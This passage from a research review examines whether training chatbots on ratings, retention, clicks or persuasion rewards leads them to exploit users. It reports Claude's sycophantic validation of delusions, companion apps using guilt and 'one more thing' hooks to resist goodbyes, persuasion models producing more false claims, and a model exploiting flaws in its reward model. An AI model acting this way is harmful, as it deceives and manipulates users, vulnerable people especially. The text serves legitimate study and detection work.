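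One measure was "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation would leave the user with false beliefs. A case counted as severe if, for instance, Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The researchers calculate that at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily.

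Claude seldom invented the false belief. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, followed by false precision about things nobody could know. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were persecuting them. Claude treated ordinary events like technical glitches as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED", and the users built more elaborate theories on each reply. In most groups of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, the distortion grew as the conversation went on.

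The researchers also measured two other risks: that users would hand over their moral judgements to Claude, and that they would let it make or script important personal decisions. By Anthropic's own summary, severe cases of the first occurred in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and of the second in about 1 in 6,000. All three risks were more common among users who showed signs of vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or isolation.

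These figures measure the potential for harm, but in 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and, in some cases, acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting someone. The true rate may be higher, since people who act on bad advice often don't come back to report it. The researchers also warn that their method gives a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

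Users ask for these answers and usually accept them, so Anthropic emphasises that they "are not being passively manipulated". This describes the conversations fairly, but the chatbot may still be exploiting a bias. People who ask whether they are right tend to want a yes, and a chatbot that always says yes exploits that tendency.

### Higher ratings for riskier conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall.

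The pattern reversed where users appeared to have acted against their own values or adopted moral judgements that were not theirs. Those conversations had a lower share of thumbs-up than average. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then wrote that they should have trusted their own intuition. The reversal is partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's regret, and people who express regret are likely to give a thumbs-down. The comparison is also between different conversations and does not follow the same people as they change their minds.

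Users who had adopted false beliefs were an exception. They still rated their conversations more favourably than average, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. This is the most troubling of the three results for training. Users who regret a conversation can give it a thumbs-down, which discourages the behaviour, but users who remain deceived have no reason to do so.

### An incentive without evidence of learning

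Training a model on these ratings could therefore reward it for validating false beliefs. But the paper does not compare Claude before and after training on user ratings, so it does not establish that such training caused the conversations it found.

This study alone does not establish even that ratings create an incentive for sycophancy. Training rewards one answer over another to the same message, but the study's ratings came from different conversations. People who seek validation might simply rate generously and have given a candid answer a thumbs-up too. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues help to fill this gap because they randomly assigned people to sycophantic or critical replies, and the sycophantic replies received higher ratings.

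Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested whether a preference model, their term for a reward model, would encourage the risky behaviour. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit it and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 32 replies to each. They then used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose from larger and larger sets of these replies. If the preference model favoured risky replies, as users appeared to, it should have chosen them more often as the sets grew. Their share neither rose nor fell substantially, which suggests that the preference model neither encouraged the behaviour nor reliably discouraged it. The language model that classified the replies was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

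Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic had released new models. The cause is unclear, because the rise was gradual and the people who left ratings may have changed, or grown more willing to discuss personal troubles. Anthropic also says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, which would be surprising if training on approval simply kept making Claude worse.

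To show that chatbots learn from user ratings to exploit cognitive biases, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with different weights on those ratings, then check how often each one confirms a false belief. Han and colleagues ran an experiment of this form at Meta, but they looked for cheerfulness and early goodbyes and did not measure whether users came away with false beliefs.

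## Companion chatbots and the effort to keep users talking

Few users rate a chatbot's replies, but a company can record when each user stops writing. Makers of companion apps, in which chatbots play friends, partners or fictional characters, have good reason to use this data. They earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so they gain when people talk for longer and come back. A chatbot can keep people talking by being better company or by making it harder to leave.

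### Choosing the reply that keeps the conversation going

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that Chai Research tested on its companion app, Chai. The researchers started with GPT-J, an open language model, and trained it further on novels and other literature because ordinary dialogue data had made its replies bland.

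They then trained a much smaller reward model on the behaviour of Chai's users. If someone left after the chatbot's tenth reply, for instance, the researchers might label the last two replies as unengaging and the first eight as engaging. The reward model learned from millions of such examples to estimate how likely a user was to keep writing after a given reply. The app then drafted four replies at a time and sent the one with the highest estimate, a method called best-of-N sampling.

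These labels could reward a chatbot for resisting a goodbye, because a reply that draws the user back in counts as engaging and a polite "good night", which usually ends the conversation, does not. Suppose that 10% of the drafts written in reply to a goodbye contain a hook, such as a promise to reveal a secret, and that the reward model scores every hook above every plain goodbye. An app that sends the highest-scoring of four drafts would then send a hook 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴), more than three times as often as the language model writes one. With 16 drafts, it would send a hook 81% of the time.

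Irvine and colleagues report that adding a reward model to a chatbot lengthened conversations by up to 70% in live A/B tests, compared with the same chatbot without one. They do not report which kinds of reply the reward model favoured. In a separate 30-day test, they compared reward models trained on different signals. A model that predicted whether the user would keep writing lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised retention, the share of users still active on day 30, by 12.1%. A model that predicted whether the user would accept a reply without requesting a new version lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. Combining the two signals raised retention the most, by 30.3%.

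Keeping someone in a conversation is therefore a different goal from bringing them back next month. Asking for a new version of a reply is close to a judgement of quality, so part of the gain in retention may reflect better replies. The paper is unfinished in places, with a few results still given as "X%", but each group in the retention tests had at least 10,000 new users.

The researchers assumed that people who keep talking are enjoying themselves. They did not measure loneliness, dependence or well-being, or ask users whether they had meant to stay so long. Because Chai had already assigned its users at random, a questionnaire on day 30 could have tested the assumption.

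### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Software can easily recognise a goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that users said goodbye in roughly 12 to 23% of conversations with three chatbots, and more often in longer conversations.

They then audited six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers read the replies and looked for emotional manipulation, such as guilt or pressure to stay. They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% for these five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, and it was the only one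 that sold no premium extras at the time.

To test whether such replies keep users talking, the researchers had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies modelled on those from the audit. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated their intention to stop using the app on a scale from 0 to 100.

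| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Guilt ("I exist solely for you") | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Pressure to answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Fear of missing out ("one more thing") | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
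| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. A sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, appeared in 3% of the manipulative replies.

The promise of "one more thing" held people longest, and it did not make them more inclined to quit the app. In a third experiment, it made people more curious but did not make them expect more enjoyment from the conversation. It also worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15. Guilt did not explain why people stayed after any of the replies, although anger explained some of the extra messages. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written back after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. In 43%, the person was polite, and one reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

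This is fairly good evidence that the replies work through curiosity and courtesy, habits that make sense between people, rather than by offering a better conversation. But they took up less than a minute and a half of participants' time on average. Participants also said goodbye because the experimenters told them to, so it is uncertain how far the replies overcame a real wish to leave.

### Where the clinging replies come from

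De Freitas and colleagues audited the apps from outside and did not establish how the replies arose. Companies may have designed the tactic by instructing their chatbots to keep users from leaving. The chatbots may have learned it from retention data, as Chai's method would allow, or picked it up from the romance novels and role-play in their training text.

The most common tactics in the audit, complaints that the user is leaving too soon and appeals to guilt, had the weakest effects in the experiment. If retention data had shaped the replies, the tactics that hold people longest should have been the most common. Chai, which is known to have selected replies for engagement, also had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five apps that used it. Neither finding is conclusive. Guilt may work better on someone who has talked to the same companion for months. Chai published its method two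 years before the audit and may have changed it since, and its competitors may have trained on retention without saying so.

Inheritance from training text explains the mix of tactics better. Clinging lovers are common in fiction, and the reply in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm puts the action between asterisks, as people do in online role-play. Irvine and colleagues used novels, so at least one company has deliberately trained a companion on fiction. Users may also have contributed. On Character.ai, for example, they write the characters, and someone may have asked for a possessive one. User-written characters cannot account for Replika, which offers a single companion and still produced manipulative replies 31% of the time.

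The audit cannot rule out company instructions as the cause of these tactics, because instructions could produce any mix of them. It found no such replies from Flourish, which shows that a companion app can operate without them. This does not identify the cause, because Flourish may differ from the other apps in its instructions, training and source text all at once.

### Differences between developers

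Tests of general-purpose models provide some evidence about origin, because researchers can run these models without the hidden instructions that companies add to their products. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, gave 14 models 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of dark pattern:

- favouring the developer's own products (brand bias)
- building a false sense of friendship (user retention)
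- sycophancy
- posing as a person
- producing harmful content
- changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it (sneaking)

Three language models graded the answers. On average, 48% contained the dark pattern that the prompt was meant to provoke. The rate was 79% for sneaking, 77% for user retention and 13% for sycophancy. The table shows the average results for each developer's models.

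| Developer | Models | All six categories | User retention (range across models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 33% | 64% (41–84%) |
| Google | 3 | 52% | 84% (78–91%) |
| OpenAI | 4 | 53% | 80% (65–95%) |
| Mistral | 2 | 57% | 79% (65–93%) |
| Meta | 1 | 61% | 97% |

Developers train their models on broadly similar internet text. If the models had merely inherited these habits from it, their rates should be similar, so the gaps suggest that developers' later choices matter. Kran and colleagues attribute the gaps to each company's values and attitude to safety. But a low rate may mean that one company trained the habit out, even if no other company trained it in. For user retention, the gap between Anthropic's models is also wider than the gap between any two developers' averages, so company values can explain only part of the variation.

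*DarkBench+*, a 2026 successor by Liu, Jing and colleagues, makes that explanation look even weaker. It tested nearly 40 models in Chinese and English, using ten categories. User retention was again very common, at 72% in Chinese and 75% in English. But in English the rate was 36% for GPT-4o and 80% for GPT-4.1, two models from the same company. The original *DarkBench* had put GPT-4o at 84%. The two benchmarks used different prompts and graders, and possibly different versions of the model, so a single rate is weak evidence of how a model behaves in general.

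Newer models still encourage attachment under pressure. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, had a language model play teenagers and adults in six-turn conversations with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The ten models avoided inviting the user to continue or come back in only 1.7% of the relevant conversations. They avoided pet names and endearments in 13.3%.

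The simulated users pushed hard for these behaviours, and an invitation to continue can be harmless, as when an assistant offers to check a second draft. Models from different developers differed much more on the wider set of tests about social relationships, avoiding the undesirable behaviour in 17% to 83% of conversations. A habit that nearly every model shares could come from similar training text, similar training methods or a very broad test. The large differences on the other tests are harder to explain without individual developers' choices.

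### Whether companions make people dependent

Dependence is more than a few extra messages after a goodbye, and studying it takes weeks or months. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) provides the best causal evidence, from randomized trials with 3,534 people. The researchers altered patterns in a model's internal activity to make its behavior more or less relationship-seeking. Over four weeks, people who talked to relationship-seeking versions enjoyed them less and less, but became more attached and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers regard this split between "liking" and "wanting" as a sign of developing dependence. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for people's psychological or social health.

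Moderately relationship-seeking models were the most appealing and produced the most attachment. Training a model to maximize appeal or attachment would therefore tend to produce a friendly companion, not an extremely clingy one. The researchers set the level of relationship-seeking themselves, so the trials show how such behaviour affects people but not whether training for retention produces it.

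Other evidence counts against the idea that companion chatbots are addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, Dolan (2026) describes a review of 12 studies. The review found that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but did not find that these bonds amount to true attachment or a behavioural addiction.

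Studies of heavy users report worse outcomes but are harder to interpret. In a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, which *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) summarizes, people who used a chatbot more ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialized less. They had chosen how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. The researchers adjusted for the many dropouts but could not randomly assign anyone to a year of companionship.

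A chatbot may also reduce human contact without using any tactic to keep users talking. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. The two-week group became slightly less lonely and met more people in person, and the difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after they resumed using AI. Some said that during the break they asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to the chatbot.

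## Models trained to persuade and to sell

Companion apps benefit when users keep talking, but campaigns and advertisers want a more specific result, such as a changed opinion, a vote or a purchase. Developers can train a model to produce that result. We can expect such a model to influence people, but it is harder to predict whether it will use better arguments or tactics that exploit cognitive biases.

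### Choosing the reply that changes minds most

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of training models to persuade. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then discussed the statement for an average of nine minutes with a language model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing their final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

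To build a reward model, the researchers collected 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o and recorded how much each participant's opinion had changed. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on these records to predict the change from the conversation so far. In later experiments, the system used best-of-N sampling, as Chai's companion app did, and at every turn sent whichever of 12 or 20 drafts was predicted to change the participant's opinion most. The persuading model did not change, so the reward model could only favour tactics that already appeared in some of the drafts.

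The reward model made two open Llama models more persuasive by 2.3 percentage points on average. It raised the effect of the smaller one, which has 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no significant difference.

### Size, instructions and personal data

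Hackenburg and colleagues compared this training with other ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | +1.6 |
| Reward model, open Llama models | +2.3 |
| Reward model, commercial models | +0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.3 |
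| Information about the participant | +0.4 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o, compared with August 2024 | +3.5 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the gap between them probably comes from OpenAI's training after the initial stage. This gap is larger than the gain the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The reward model may have helped commercial models less because their drafts were too similar for choosing among them to matter much.

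Personalization had little effect, even when the system had a participant's age, party, initial opinion and reasons for holding it. None of the three methods the researchers tried added more than one point. This counts against the common fear that persuasive AI will work mainly by finding each person's weaknesses. But every participant revealed something about themselves during the conversation, so even the models without personalization could adapt to what people wrote.

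### More claims, and more false ones

The researchers gave the models one of eight sets of instructions, several of which drew on psychological theories of persuasion. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views, both did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

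GPT-4o then counted the factual claims in each conversation. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion that the experiments produced, and 75% among commercial models.

The number of claims explains the effect of the instructions better than the effect of the reward model, which added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models. At 0.3 points per claim, those account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points gained. The rest presumably came from other features of the chosen replies, such as which facts they used or how they presented them. The information finding is therefore better evidence about a strategy that people wrote into the instructions than about what optimization produced.

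Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation and only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model lowered the accuracy of the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points.

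The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinions by 15.9 points. They made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation had between five and six claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That works out to six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with roughly one in the average conversation.

The false claims may be a by-product of the pressure to supply more facts. Across the experiments, inaccurate claims did not make conversations more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The researchers also told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, but this did not make it more persuasive. That test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

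### Whether abundant facts exploit a bias

These results are the best evidence that a model can persuade without exploiting biases. The models did best when they offered facts, and people are supposed to change their minds when they learn something relevant. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, people whose belief had weakened also overwhelmingly credited the AI's facts, evidence and logic. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations, found that language models persuade mainly through evidence and structured reasoning, whereas people rely more on emotion and social pressure.

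The objection to this account is that people can use the number of facts itself as a shortcut. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) summarizes a long-standing psychological theory that distinguishes two routes to persuasion. People on the central route examine the argument, while those on the peripheral route, which is the usual one, judge it by cues that take less effort. A participant who faces 22 claims in a few minutes can check hardly any of them, and may conclude that a position with so much support must be right. The number of claims, like length or a confident tone, stops being a useful guide once a model can produce such cues at will.

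A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), supports this objection. It reports that the total number of claims predicts persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and suggests that people may treat the number of arguments as a cue. Participants who weighed the evidence carefully should have given false claims less weight if they could tell which claims were false. They may not have been able to, so this result does not prove that they used a shortcut.

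The same study pitted AI against 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. The AI was 4.6 points more persuasive. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This confirms that volume matters but doesn't favor either explanation, because shorter replies contain both less real evidence and fewer impressive-looking claims.

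Asking people why they were persuaded cannot settle which explanation is right either, since someone impressed by the sheer number of facts would also credit the facts. A better test would keep the useful evidence the same and add claims that are true but irrelevant. If people became more convinced, they would be using the number of claims as a shortcut. Researchers could also quiz participants about the issue afterwards. The *Science* study measured changes in opinion on political questions that have no correct answer, so it cannot show whether people's judgement got worse.

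Accurate facts can mislead when the speaker leaves out the other side. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot intends to persuade them makes it less persuasive, which suggests that some people had mistaken one-sided advocacy for neutral information. That study used one of the *Science* study's prompts with a newer model, which made 2.9 times as many claims per message, so checking them may be getting harder.

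On balance, the evidence shows that these models persuade largely by supplying information, some of it false. It is plausible but unproven that they succeed partly because people take the amount of information as a sign of its quality.

### Winning over simulated customers, voters and followers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competing for an audience makes models less honest. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source in all three tasks.

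GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters. Each character compared two messages about the same product, candidate or event, gave its thoughts and picked one. Neither of the two training methods rewarded the models for deception. In the simpler method, the model learned to imitate the message that most characters preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the characters' thoughts.

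After training, the models competed against their original versions, so a 50% win rate would be a tie. GPT-4o checked the sales messages for misrepresentation and the messages in the other two tasks for figures that were not in the source. El and Zou call such figures disinformation. The table gives the results for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Messages with misrepresentation or invented figures, before and after |
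|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description mentioned no material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. The share of campaign speeches with populist language also increased, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. One speech changed from praising the candidate as a defender of the Constitution to attacking "the radical progressive left".

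El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as a 188.6% rise in disinformation for Qwen on social media. That rise, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49, is real. But the 14% increase in misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches is about three more pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. The paper's headline figures for sales and elections also pair a gain from one model or training method with a harm from another.

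The deception explains little of the models' success. Even if the Qwen posts with invented figures had won every contest, they would have contributed only about 2.4 of the 7.5 points by which the model beat a tie. Most of the gain must have come from other changes, such as a livelier style. Invented details may have come with that style, much as false claims came with the demand for more facts.

What the models learned depended on the audience. El and Zou's second audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether its members lived in a city, gave weaker results. Misrepresentation and populism still increased on average, but invented figures in campaign speeches did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, which had risen with the first audience, fell slightly.

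Simulated audiences may also react differently from people. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that ordinary language models playing the listener fail to reproduce how human beliefs change during a conversation. They scored 64 on a scale of human likeness, against 80 for a human reference. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications, and that a simulated audience may prefer writing that resembles its own.

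In one test, people chose between sales pitches from Llama before and after training. They chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925 (56.2%), close to its result with the simulated customers, so the gain in appeal carried over to people. The test did not examine whether people believed misleading pitches, and there were too few such pitches to account for much of the result.

Whether the deception exploits a bias depends on the task. A false claim about silicone and a chatbot's lie that a booking went through can both work without exploiting one. Populist speeches are more likely to exploit a bias, because they divide people into "us" and "them" and may draw on loyalty to one's own group. But a voter may sincerely want a combative candidate, and El and Zou did not ask the real participants about politics.

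Later work has made training against simulated listeners more effective. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, rewarded a model after every turn according to how the simulated listener's beliefs had changed, as estimated from the listener model's internal probabilities. The trained model won full acceptance 52.5% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the best untrained one. A model trained this way may learn quirks specific to the simulated listener as well as traits the listener shares with people.

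### An advertising model trained on clicks

Meta's advertising system offers businesses reworded versions of their advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used the reactions of real customers to train a model called AdLlama to write versions that attract more clicks.

Advertisers on Facebook had long tested several human-written texts for the same advertisement, much as Upworthy tested headlines. The researchers collected about 7 million pairs in which only the main text differed, and trained a reward model to predict which text had the higher click rate. It was right about 57% of the time on new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They then used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write texts that the reward model scored highly.

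During training, the model tended to write overly long texts, so the researchers penalized length. After too many training steps, the scores kept rising but the texts became repetitive or irrelevant, because the model had begun to exploit flaws in the reward model. The researchers therefore used a second reward model and a small number of human judgements to pick an earlier version.

In a ten-week test in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good advertisements. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate, about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The difference is statistically significant, but the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their texts, which suggests that they liked what it wrote.

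This is good evidence that reinforcement learning on click data can change how real people respond to advertising. Jiang and colleagues published no analysis of what AdLlama had learned to write, so the evidence doesn't show how it changed those responses. For a bookshop's advertisement, it might have learned to mention the opening hours, which helps the reader, or to claim falsely that a sale ends tonight. Either could raise the click rate. The researchers call clicks a proxy for purchases, and they did not report how many customers bought something, asked for a refund or felt misled.

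Advertisers also influenced the result, because they chose which of the model's texts to use and could edit them first. Meta's delivery system then favoured the texts that performed best. An advertiser might have rejected or welcomed a false claim about a sale.

Meta could answer much of this by counting the false claims, invented deadlines and appeals to fear in the texts that AdLlama and the imitation model write for the same advertisements. Researchers already do something similar in simulations. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a language model checks a prosecutor's arguments to a juror for named techniques, including misrepresentation of the evidence.

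### Models told to manipulate

In several well-known experiments on AI manipulation, researchers instruct a model to manipulate people rather than training it to persuade. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, participants discussed imaginary decisions with an AI agent, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some agents had hidden instructions to steer people towards a harmful option. In emotional dilemmas, participants moved towards a harmful choice in about 42% of cases with these agents and 13% with a neutral one.

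For financial decisions, the figure was about 60% with the manipulative agents. The paper reports both 28.3% and 35.8% for the neutral agent, but the gap is large either way. Most participants still called the manipulative agents helpful.

Google DeepMind's study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, was much larger, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal, which was to influence their views on public policy, investments or food supplements. In one condition, it was told to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In another, it had the same goal but was told not to deceive anyone or invent information. A control group read cards that also favoured one side.

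In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was not. The extra manipulation did not make the model significantly more persuasive. The results for investments were similar on three of four measures. In the supplement conversations, instructing the model to manipulate led it to win over more people who had initially disagreed.

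Appeals to fear or guilt may even have backfired, since participants were less likely to be persuaded when the model used them. They were more likely to be persuaded when it disparaged another group or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

These experiments measure how susceptible people are to tactics that researchers asked a model to use. They cannot show that a model trained to make sales or change opinions would discover those tactics, because no model was rewarded for using them. The DeepMind results also give some reason to doubt that it would. If appeals to fear and guilt really do put people off, a model rewarded for changing minds would learn to avoid them.

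## How learned exploitation is detected, and what the methods miss

Google DeepMind's researchers knew which manipulative tactics to look for because they had told their model to use them. When a system learns a tactic from clicks or ratings, researchers don't know in advance what it is. They have to find it by comparing one feed with another, a model with an earlier version, or people's choices with what they think of those choices later. These comparisons can miss the tactic or find a difference that has nothing to do with a cognitive bias.

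### Comparing two feeds

A feed audit, like the one on Twitter, compares a ranked feed with a chronological one for the same person. If the ranked posts are angrier, the platform's selection caused the difference.

Selection involves more than the engagement formula, though. Twitter's ranked feed included posts by strangers, which the chronological feed lacked, so some of the extra anger may have come from this wider pool. Epstein and colleagues avoided this problem on X by estimating the algorithm's effect only for posts from accounts that people followed. A chronological feed has its own slant, because it favours whoever posts most often. A company can also change its ranking during a study, as Meta did in 2020.

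Even a clean audit measures only what people see. Showing a bias takes a second measurement, such as what users say they want.

### Comparing a model before and after optimization

To test a chatbot, researchers can give the same prompts to versions from before and after training. The evidence is better when they vary the strength of one reward, as Meta's researchers did with hearts, because other changes are unlikely to increase along with it. Models released by a company months apart are a poor substitute because they usually also differ in data and instructions. Averages can also hide opposite effects on different prompts, as with sycophancy.

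The result depends on what the researchers count. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader that first labels the user's claim, for example as valid, refuted, contested or a matter of faith. The grader then places the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement, and flags the answer only if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

The grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 answers, and experts' labels on 93% of 99 others. This agreement is good, but the differences under study are often small. If a grader is wrong 8% of the time in each direction, a true gap of 3 percentage points between two models shrinks to about 2.5. It is worse if training changes a model's style in a way that makes the grader err more often, because the added errors then look like an effect of training.

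### Scoring pairs of answers

To test a reward model, researchers can write two answers to the same prompt, one flattering and one candid, and see which it scores higher. If it consistently scores flattering answers higher, training on its scores will tend to reward flattery. The test takes few resources and can alert developers to the problem before training begins.

The test doesn't show that a model will learn to flatter, because if the model rarely flatters, training has little flattery to reinforce. It also doesn't show whether people share the reward model's preference, and for jargon they often did not. Outsiders can rarely run the test on commercial chatbots because the reward models are private.

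### Asking people later, and checking their accuracy

If people soon regret a choice, or say they would not want to make it again, the system that encouraged it may have exploited an impulse. The best way to test this is to randomly assign people to two systems and ask both groups the same questions weeks later.

Later endorsement fails to detect exploitation when the system has altered people's tastes or when people remain deceived, such as the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs. Asking people about their preferences before they use the system would help with altered tastes but not with deception.

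Researchers can check people's judgements against known answers instead of relying on their satisfaction. Wen and colleagues did this before and after RLHF. Afterwards, 71% and 76% of evaluators were less accurate in the two reading set-ups, as were 90% in programming, so the overall decline did not come from a few gullible people.

The method needs questions with an answer key, which rules out most personal advice. Its results also depend on the time limit and on the evaluators' skill, neither of which Wen and colleagues varied. They found that more evaluators were fully certain of wrong answers in the reading task after the model was trained. But they designed the bonuses to discourage "unsure" answers, so those figures are less reliable.

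### Simulated users and real conversations

With simulated users, experimenters know which users reward bad advice, so they can check whether the model identifies them. But the model may learn the simulator's habits rather than those of real people. Williams and colleagues used a small Llama model to simulate most of their users, but replaced it with GPT-4o mini in the setting about harmful acts because the Llama model's behaviour was not realistic enough.

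Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent every model the same prewritten messages, with no user reacting to its replies. This makes models easy to compare, but a tactic that takes several turns cannot appear. The messages may also fail to apply the intended pressure. Each was supposed to use one tactic, such as flattery or hostility. Two other language models checked 210 of them and found the assigned tactic in 76%, but agreed that it was the main one in only 23%. The results are therefore better evidence that a model gives way under pressure than of which kind of pressure works.

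Classifiers run on real conversations show what happens in ordinary use and roughly how often, but there is no untrained version of the chatbot to compare against. When harms are rare, many of the flagged conversations are also false alarms. Suppose 760 of a million conversations are severe cases, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the rest. It will flag 684 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. A transcript may also lack a crucial fact, such as that a booking failed or what the user did the next day.

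### Detecting rigged rewards from behaviour

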